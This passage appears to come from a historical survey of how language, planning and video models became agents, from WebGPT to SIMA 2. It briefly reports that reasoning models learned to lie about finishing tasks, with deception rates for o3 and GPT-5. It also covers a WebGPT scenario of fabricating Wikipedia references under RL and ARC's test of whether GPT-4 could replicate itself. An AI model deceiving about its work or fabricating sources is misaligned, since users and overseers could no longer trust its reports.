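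The second way of using the reward model worked better. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitating model 68% of the time. They preferred the RL model's answers only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little. This is partly because a larger batch is more likely to include an excellent answer. If one answer in 20 is excellent, a batch of 64 contains at least one 96% of the time. Each attempt could also visit different websites, and the reward model scored the results afterwards. The best version of WebGPT therefore used no RL, but it still used the learned reward model to select its answers.

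Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labellers preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time over the most popular Reddit answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. But WebGPT also gave an answer, based on an unreliable website, that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

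Nakano and colleagues wrote that if a model like WebGPT could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and RL would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. They thought the actual risk was very low because WebGPT could only search and follow existing links. They wanted stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models access to the web, even during training.

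### Acting by asking for a result

Other researchers borrowed the transformer and left the text behind. In June 2021, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained one on records of play, each written as a sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is the situation, a is the action and R is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that point to the end of the record. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it, including the return. To use it as an agent, someone fills in the return they want.

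Take a building with rooms A, B and C and an exit, where every move costs one point. The records contain a random walk from A to B, back to A, on to C and out. The returns-to-go along it are −4, −3, −2 and −1. The walker was in room A twice, and went to B when the return was −4 and to C when it was −2. A model that only imitated the walker would be equally likely to choose either room. If we ask for −2, the sequence goes like this:

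| Return requested | Room | Predicted action | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | A | Go to C | −1 |
| −1 | C | Go to the exit | −1 |
| 0 | Exit | | |

After each move, the program subtracts the reward just received from the request, so −2 becomes −1. The agent gets out in two moves, although the walker took four.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger version of this, with 1,000 random walks among 20 points, and the model's paths were close to the shortest possible. In another test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Trained on 10,000 random attempts, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. CQL, a leading RL method for learning from fixed records, succeeded 13.3% of the time, and plain imitation 1.6%. On Atari games the results were mixed. Decision Transformer reached 268% of a professional gamer's score in Breakout, against 211% for CQL,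 but only 15% in Q\*bert, against 104%.

Much of Decision Transformer's benefit may come from favouring good examples. With plentiful data on simulated bodies, imitating only the best tenth of the records worked just as well. With the much smaller Atari data, that method failed, scoring 29% in Breakout, so Decision Transformer was also learning something from the poorly played games.

Conditioning has two further weaknesses. First, it can treat luck as skill. Suppose 100 people each buy a £1 lottery ticket and one wins £50. A model trained on these records and asked for a £49 profit will predict buying a ticket, although the average buyer loses 50p. Chen and colleagues suggest conditioning on a range of possible returns in such cases. Second, it is poor at combining parts of different records. Suppose one walk goes from A to B and then wanders, and another goes from B straight to the exit.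 A planner would join the two into a quick route from A. But no recorded walk left A for B with a return of −2, so the model has little reason to predict that move. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "the central limitation" of the method. It isn't absolute, since 15.8% of the paths in Chen and colleagues' larger test were new combinations.

Decision Transformer has no lag of its own because it was trained to act from the start. It appeared four years after the transformer, but other groups had used transformers in ordinary RL agents by 2020.

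### Plans drawn like pictures

*Diffusion models* generate images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, May 2022) applied diffusion to plans. Its system, Diffuser, treats a plan as a grid of numbers, with one column for each time step and rows for the situation and the action. After training on recorded behaviour, it turns noise into a new plan. A user can steer it by fixing the first and last columns at the start and the goal and letting the network fill in the middle, as image programs fill in a missing part of a photograph. Alternatively, each time Diffuser removes some noise, the user can nudge the plan in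 the direction that a separate network predicts will raise the reward. In both cases, the probability of a plan τ is proportional to p(τ) × h(τ), where p measures how realistic the plan is and h measures how well it serves the goal. Changing the goal changes only h, so the predictor does not need retraining.

In mazes where the only reward was at the goal, Diffuser averaged 119.5 on a scale where 100 is an expert program's score. IQL, the best RL method in the comparison, averaged 47.0. When the goal moved at the start of every episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 and IQL fell to 16.9. On simulated walking and running, Diffuser averaged 77.5, slightly above Decision Transformer's 74.7 and slightly below the best specialised methods.

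Diffuser also produces all the steps of a plan together, so it doesn't build each one on the mistakes of the last. Such compounding errors had held back earlier world models. When Janner and colleagues used the same network as an ordinary world model inside a standard planner, it performed no better than random. The agent's success depended on how the planner used the predictions as well as on their quality.

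*Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a review, lists Diffuser (2022) as the first paper on planning with diffusion models. These models were first proposed in 2015 but became good at generating images only in 2020, so the lag is seven years or two, depending on the starting date.

### SayCan

A language model can describe how to clean up a spill, but its suggestions may be useless to a particular robot. It might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one. In April 2022, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by letting the language model choose only among skills that the robot had already learned. Their system, SayCan, gives each skill the score

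P(skill's description | instruction and steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | what the robot sees).

The first factor comes from the language model and measures how well the skill fits as the next step of a written plan. The second comes from a network trained with RL on attempts at the skill. Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

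| Skill | Fits the instruction | Likely to succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The robot looks for a sponge. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores every skill again. This cycle repeats until "done" has the highest score.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, from "Let go of the coke can" to a request for a drink and a snack after a workout. A later revision of the paper reports results with PaLM, Google's 540-billion-weight language model. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the second factor, SayCan chose a correct sequence for only 67% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. When the team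 gave the instructions directly to the robot's skill network, with no language model, the robot completed none of them.

A better language model also improved the robot's performance. With FLAN, a smaller model, SayCan planned correctly 70% of the time and succeeded 61% of the time. Even with the larger model, about two thirds of the errors came from the language model, often because it stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. SayCan could detect a failed skill only through the success estimates for the next step.

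### ReAct

WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations, and SayCan needed a robot with trained skills. In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) showed that PaLM could act with only a prompt. The prompt contains one to six examples of someone solving a similar task, each written as a series of thoughts, actions and results. The model continues the pattern, and a scaffold carries out the actions. A thought, such as a plan to search for one person and then another, is only added to the record. Auto-GPT used the same kind of loop five months later.

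Yao and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and FEVER has claims to check. For both, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page and give an answer. In ALFWorld, a typical chore was to find a pepper shaker and put it in a drawer. In WebShop, the model had to buy a product that met a customer's requirements from a simulated shop with 1.18 million items. The table gives the percentage of successes, using the best of six prompts for ALFWorld.

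| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, thoughts only | 29.4 | 56.3 | not tested | not tested |
| PaLM, actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| PaLM with ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Specially trained system | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

ReAct did far worse on the questions than systems trained for the purpose, but much better on the tasks that required a series of actions, even though the system trained for ALFWorld had learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of chore. When PaLM acted without generating thoughts, it lost track of what it had already seen, and in one game it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one. When it did generate thoughts, its most common mistake on HotpotQA was faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions.

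*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance. If that explanation is right, ReAct showed less about reasoning than its inventors believed. It still got a useful result from a predictor six months after the predictor was published, using a handful of examples instead of a training run.

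Yao and colleagues also tried GPT-3, which did better than PaLM. So the method might have worked in 2020, when GPT-3 was released, if someone had written such a prompt. But by 2022 OpenAI was offering versions of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, and the original base model might have done worse.

### What people thought these models were in 2022

Ahn and colleagues saw language models as stores of knowledge cut off from the world. In their view, a model had never observed the consequences of what it wrote, so a robot had to act as its "hands and eyes". Yao and colleagues treated language models as policies and noted that this use was becoming popular. Others called them simulators, which can imitate many different agents without being agents themselves.

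These descriptions are compatible. A base model does nothing until a program calls it, and it has no stake in what happens next. But much of its training text shows people pursuing goals, so predicting that text well includes predicting what someone with a goal would do. ReAct's examples worked by making the most likely next line one that such a person would write.

Views on how far this could go also varied widely. In July 2020, a reader quoted by Marginal Revolution was "increasingly convinced" that language models might lead to general intelligence. The people building agents were more cautious, and their results gave them reason to be. SayCan completed fewer than half of its longest tasks, and ReAct bought the right product 40% of the time, compared with 60% for human experts. Yao and colleagues warned that connecting a language model to real websites or machines could let it take harmful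 actions, and they limited their own agent to Wikipedia and a shop where it couldn't spend money. They also expected training on more tasks, combined with RL, to produce stronger agents.

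## Language models become working agents, 2023 to 2026

ReAct used a prompt and a simple loop to enable a language model to find a pepper shaker in a text game. In the spring of 2023, thousands of people found that the same method failed at most work on a real computer. Language models became useful agents after developers trained them with rewards for solving problems and then for using tools, and the first widely used products arrived in 2025. By then, the leading companies were releasing models that could already act, so outsiders no longer saw a model that only predicted text before they saw the agent made from it.

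### GPT-4 and Auto-GPT

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after training the base model on human feedback to follow instructions. Before the release, testers had also made an early version into an agent. According to OpenAI's system card, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, put the model in a loop in which it could run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers wanted to know whether it could earn money and set up new copies of itself, and found that it was bad at this. Their team later became METR, which measures what AI agents can do.

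The public version took 16 days. On 30 March, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that worked like this:

1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals.
2. The program writes a prompt with the goals, some rules, a list of commands and a record of recent events. The commands include searching the web, reading a page, writing a file, running code and starting another agent.
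3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format, with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command.
4. The program displays the command and waits for the user to approve it.
5. The program runs the command, saves the result and goes back to step 2.

Step 4 made Auto-GPT a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but users could turn that step off by starting the program in "continuous mode". According to the instructions, this mode was dangerous and might make the program run forever. By the end of April, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

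Most people who tried Auto-GPT got little work out of it. Suppose someone asks it to compare the prices of five kettles. It searches the web, opens a shop's page, and shortens the page to a summary that omits the price. So GPT-4 searches again in nearly the same words and gets the same page. GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words, so the program soon had to drop the record of earlier attempts. The program could retrieve old notes that resembled the current situation, but these didn't necessarily show what it had already tried. Nothing outside GPT-4 checked whether a step had worked.

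Errors also compound, as they do in world models. If any mistake ruins the result, an agent must get 98.6% of its steps right to complete half of its 50-step tasks, and 99.86% to complete half of its 500-step tasks. At GPT-4's original price of 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens, a 50-step attempt with a full prompt at each step cost about $12, whether or not it succeeded.

### Early scores and later ones

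Two sets of tasks from 2023 show how weak these agents were. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for managing code. An agent might have to find a customer's most recent order or post a message, and a program checks the outcome. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 2,294 real problems reported in 12 Python projects. The model must change the code so the project's tests pass.

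| Test | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4: 14.4% (July 2023) | OpenAI's computer-using agent: 58.1% (January 2025); GPT-5.4: 67.3% on a corrected version (March 2026) |
| SWE-bench | Claude 2: 2.0% (October 2023) | GPT-5: 74.9% (August 2025); Claude Mythos Preview: 93.9% (April 2026) |

People completed 78.2% of the WebArena tasks. The later SWE-bench results are for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that programmers had confirmed were solvable, so the earlier and later scores in that row aren't strictly comparable.

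Some of the early improvement came from better scaffolds. In 2024, a group that included SWE-bench's creators built SWE-agent, a scaffold with a file viewer that displayed 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. Without any further training, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench with this scaffold, up from 1.3% when it received some relevant files and had to write the whole change at once.

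Most employers also require more than a passing test. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A change can fix the reported problem and still be badly written or break something that no test covers.

### Rewards for correct answers

Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for text that people liked, and the model learned to copy because their labellers liked copying. Labellers' preferences have less influence when a model is trained on mathematics problems with known answers, because a program can check its answers against the correct ones. The program can also mark millions of answers with little computation.

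OpenAI announced the first major model trained this way, o1, on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a long *chain of thought*, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI reported that the results kept improving with more RL and more time to think, but it didn't publish the method.

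DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its own method four months later. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In the first experiment, DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, but no examples of good reasoning. It gave the model one reward for a correct final answer and another for separating its reasoning from the answer.

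The learning rule, *group relative policy optimisation*, compares several answers to the same problem. If answer i earns a reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are right and score 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. The rule limits the size of each change and, like Ziegler and colleagues' method, penalises drifting too far from the original model.

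If all 16 answers are wrong, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on how good the predictor already is. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a 1% success rate, the chance is 15%, and at 0.01% it is 0.16%. This may explain why a fairly simple idea worked so well on 2024 models but not on GPT-2.

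The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 71.0% of the AIME problems, up from 15.6% before the RL. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as training went on, and it began to recheck its own steps. They were also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained the final model, R1, in four stages:

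1. The base model learned to imitate a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It went through RL on checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. DeepSeek used this model to generate many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and trained the base model again on the combined set.
4. A last round of RL combined checkable problems with rewards for being helpful and harmless.

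DeepSeek compared R1 with the ordinary chat version of V3, which was built on the same base model:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (changes to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |

R1 improved much less at changing real software than at short programming problems. DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. It also said R1 was worse than V3 at calling functions, which is how a model uses tools.

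DeepSeek released V3 and its base model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a model trained on reward, 25 days later, on 20 January 2025. The gap between releases overstates how long this step took inside the company, because DeepSeek was already training models to reason before it published V3. The chat version of V3 had learned partly from the output of an early R1 model. R1 was hardly an agent, since its training episodes ended as soon as it gave an answer. DeepSeek released V3.1, which it had trained to use tools, in August 2025, eight months after V3. V3.1 solved 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while an updated R1 solved 44.6% in the same setup.

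### Rewards for using tools

Training a model to use tools extends the same method from one answer to a series of actions. Suppose the task is to fix a program that crashes when a user enters a date in February. The model opens files, changes a line, runs the program, gets a new error and tries something else. It earns the reward if the final program passes a hidden set of tests. The learning rule treats the whole series as one long answer, but developers usually exclude the tools' output because the model didn't generate it. An action that looked useless at the time, such as running the program before changing anything, becomes more likely if it tends to lead to success.

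OpenAI used this method to train a version of its reasoning model o3 on difficult browsing tasks. The resulting agent, Deep Research, launched on 2 February 2025. It searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with references. WebGPT had done a simpler version of this job in December 2021, so it took a little over three years to go from experiment to product.

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May. It runs in a programmer's command line, where it reads and edits files, runs tests and saves its changes. Its scaffold resembles Auto-GPT's. It also asks for permission before risky steps, though users can turn this off. The main difference from Auto-GPT was the model. By November 2025, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

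Claude Code's general release came 26 months after GPT-4's publication and five years after GPT-3's. Claude Code ran on a newer model than either, so both figures measure how long it took to turn this kind of predictor, rather than any particular model, into an agent.

Even in 2025, the improvement was gradual. The programmer Simon Willison puts the turning point for coding agents in November of that year, when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made them noticeably more useful. Yann Dubois, a researcher who worked on OpenAI's later models, attributes the sudden change to reliability (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*). Judging by the step-by-step arithmetic for Auto-GPT, a small fall in the error rate can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

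#### Models released as agents

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that decides how long to think and can carry out multi-step requests using several tools. All ChatGPT users got access to it, and paying users could run it the same day in Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. OpenAI didn't publish the base model.

For models like GPT-5, the publicly visible lag between base model and agent is zero. OpenAI needed time to turn its base model into GPT-5, but outsiders can't see when that work began. They didn't learn how well OpenAI's recent base models predict text until November 2026, after some of those models had been working inside agents for months. The lag can still be measured for companies that publish their base models, such as DeepSeek.

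Later models also manage other agents. Willison (2026) quotes a review that found GPT-6.2 Astra good at directing a group of subagents during long tasks. But after two hours of building a video game level, the model stopped to ask its user which of two obscurely named video files a reviewer should write to.

Reward training also had side effects. OpenAI acknowledged that reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task because doing so can earn a reward. When its researchers removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In samples of real conversations, OpenAI estimated that 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's were deceptive. Bengio and colleagues see this as a natural result of training on reward. OpenAI released agents to the public while reporting that it had reduced deception but not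 eliminated it, which counts against Karnofsky's forecast that developers would wait until they were very confident.

### How long a task can agents complete?

Scores on a fixed set of tasks stop being informative once agents solve nearly all of them. METR therefore measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time human experts typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

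METR combined three sets of software and research tasks, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes as taking people between one second and 16 hours. It paid experts to do them and recorded their times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model then attempted each task about eight times, mostly in the same simple scaffold. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

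P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of the tasks that take a person eight hours.

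In March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Later models improved quickly:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
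| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's inventors. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end implies that the horizon had doubled slightly faster than every five months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast much too conservative.

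The interval is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) had added tasks to its set in January, but the newest models could already do most of the new ones. If an agent succeeds at nearly every task, the point where the curve crosses 50% success lies beyond the data. The human times for many of the longest tasks were also estimated rather than measured.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute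 tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore much harder, and more impressive, than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks a program can check. In one of the new tests, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of the designs useful, but they rated Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar", whereas designs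 by models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

### Prediction speeds up

While agents were improving, outsiders could not easily tell whether their underlying predictors were improving too. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most methods in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large amount of data, and that progress in prediction should therefore be the best guide to progress in AI.

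The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called pre-training loss. It is the average of log(1/p) over all the tokens in a text that the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A lower value means better prediction. Willems and colleagues minimised the same quantity to compress files. OpenAI measured it on text from its own private code, which can't have been in anyone else's training data.

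overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The differences look small, but they multiply over a text. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes an average passage of 100 tokens e^15, or about 3 million, times as likely.

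In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published results, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

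That extrapolation is uncertain for several reasons. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that progress sped up because OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. On this account, the fast line is mostly catching up and should flatten again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the change is an artefact of the measurement but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small sample of text. The models also split text into tokens in different ways, which can change the loss per token.

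Still, loss has clearly fallen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents the data as evidence against the common belief that pre-training had stopped improving. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported a similar record for Anthropic, whose models' loss has also fallen.

### How much of the gain reaches agents?

OpenAI's models show that agents can improve greatly while prediction hardly improves. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released nearly three years after GPT-4, was little better at prediction. In those years, OpenAI's models went from failing inside Auto-GPT to doing hours of programming. GPT-4o and o3 are a closer comparison because they had about the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their overall capability scores as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference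 to reinforcement learning.

To separate the two kinds of progress, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared 19 reasoning models whose base models are public. Ivanov measured how well each base model predicted new text, and fitted the formula

capability = a − b × loss + c × release date.

Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The constant c, the yearly gain for models whose base models predict equally well, was 6.9 points. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) didn't depend on better prediction.

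The other 48% may not come entirely from better prediction, because companies that trained better base models may also have been better at RL, and the formula doesn't separate the two effects. Ivanov also doubts that the figure would carry over to the leading closed models, and the index covers much more than agents. Still, the result suggests that both kinds of training matter, as we would expect from the arithmetic of DeepSeek's method. A better base model solves more problems at least occasionally, so RL has more successes to learn from.

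The effect of RL also depends on what it trains models to do. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML V2, did not. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests the reason is that companies hadn't been training their models for such conditions.

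The evidence about how the 2026 acceleration affected agents is mixed. The effect was large in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and smaller in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff had done, and no model met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that their agents complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, while projections from METR's tests for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections had implied.

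Some of this gap may come from differences in the tasks. If 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR's tasks are all supposed to be possible and clearly stated. But unclear requests are a normal part of work, and an agent that can't deal with them is less useful than its test scores suggest.

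Agents may also keep improving even if prediction does not. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit but think existing base models might already be good enough for RL alone to produce an AI that does research better than people. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit would push companies to rely more on RL, which has its own alignment problems.

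## Video generators become simulators and robot controllers, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, companies were training video generators on internet video much as they trained language models on internet text. The user describes a scene, and the model generates a few seconds of footage. These models only predict video, but researchers have since built agents with them in two ways. Some agents practise or take tests inside generated worlds. In other systems, the generator itself steers a robot. Google DeepMind already had an agent acting in its three-dimensional generated worlds on the day it announced them. NVIDIA took 12 months to turn another company's published generator into a robot controller.

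### Worlds that respond to actions

An agent can practise in a video only if its actions change what happens next. In October 2023, Sherry Yang, Yilun Du and colleagues presented UniSim, one of the first realistic video generators to allow this. They trained it on robot recordings, videos of people and other data, so it could respond to both instructions such as "open the drawer" and exact movements of a robot arm. Policies trained entirely inside UniSim then worked on a real robot.

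In February 2024, OpenAI described its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated plausible footage of the game, including the player's moves. But neither a user nor an agent could choose those moves, so Sora was a passive model in Zhu's sense.

Internet videos of games rarely record which buttons the player pressed. Google DeepMind's Genie, also from February 2024, got around this by inferring the actions. During training, one network compares two successive frames and picks one of eight codes, and another network has to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code. With so few codes available, each comes to stand for something useful, such as moving left or jumping. A user can then play by choosing codes. Later versions produced larger and more stable worlds:

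| Version | Announced | Generated worlds | How long they stay consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | Two-dimensional | Memory of 16 frames |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Three-dimensional, 360 lines of pixels | 60 seconds at most, often less |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720 lines, 24 frames a second | Several minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Adds sound | A few minutes |

The details about Genie 2 and 3 come from Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* and NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. The details about the latest version come from Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*.

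Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a way to give agents an endless supply of new training environments. The same announcement showed SIMA, its agent that follows written instructions in video games, in a generated world with two doors, where it opened whichever one the user named. SIMA was also doing tasks in Genie 3 at that model's launch. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* adds that the simulation responds only to the agent's actions and has no information about the agent's goal. Withholding the goal matters because a generator that receives it may simply generate a success. For example, if the prompt mentions a search for a red barn, the generator will probably put one nearby.

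Genie 4's robotics demonstration lacks this protection. Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, writes a detailed plan for a robot, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. If a caption mentions lifting a cup and the robot in the video lifts one, we learn that Genie 4 followed the caption, but little about whether the plan would work on a real robot.

### An agent that practises without human teachers

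*SIMA 2* (2025) describes the next version of SIMA. Google DeepMind started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of its main language model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing video games. The agent receives frames from the screen and outputs key presses and mouse movements. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Prompting a model in a loop, which had been enough for ReAct to do chores in a text game, was therefore not enough for these games.

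The team then had the agent learn a new Viking survival game, ASKA, without any human demonstrations. One copy of Gemini looked at the current situation and suggested a task that the agent could probably do. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another copy of Gemini watched the video and scored the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trained on the scored attempts. The team measured improvement on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and going to sleep in a shelter. Over several rounds, the agent's scores rose above 50 across the list, coming close to human players' scores and sometimes exceeding them.

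These scores come from the same kind of judge that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. The team had adjusted the judge's instructions to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of videos. Training also weakened some of the model's other abilities. It scored 15% lower than the original Gemini on AIME mathematics problems and 20% lower on a difficult science test.

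SIMA 2 could also find its way to named places in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, although it had trained only in games and research simulators. The team reports that it improved itself there too. Trained models supplied the world, the tasks and the reward, so this was imagination training with almost nothing left for a programmer to write. However, the published evidence is mostly examples, and Genie 3's worlds suited walking around better than handling objects.

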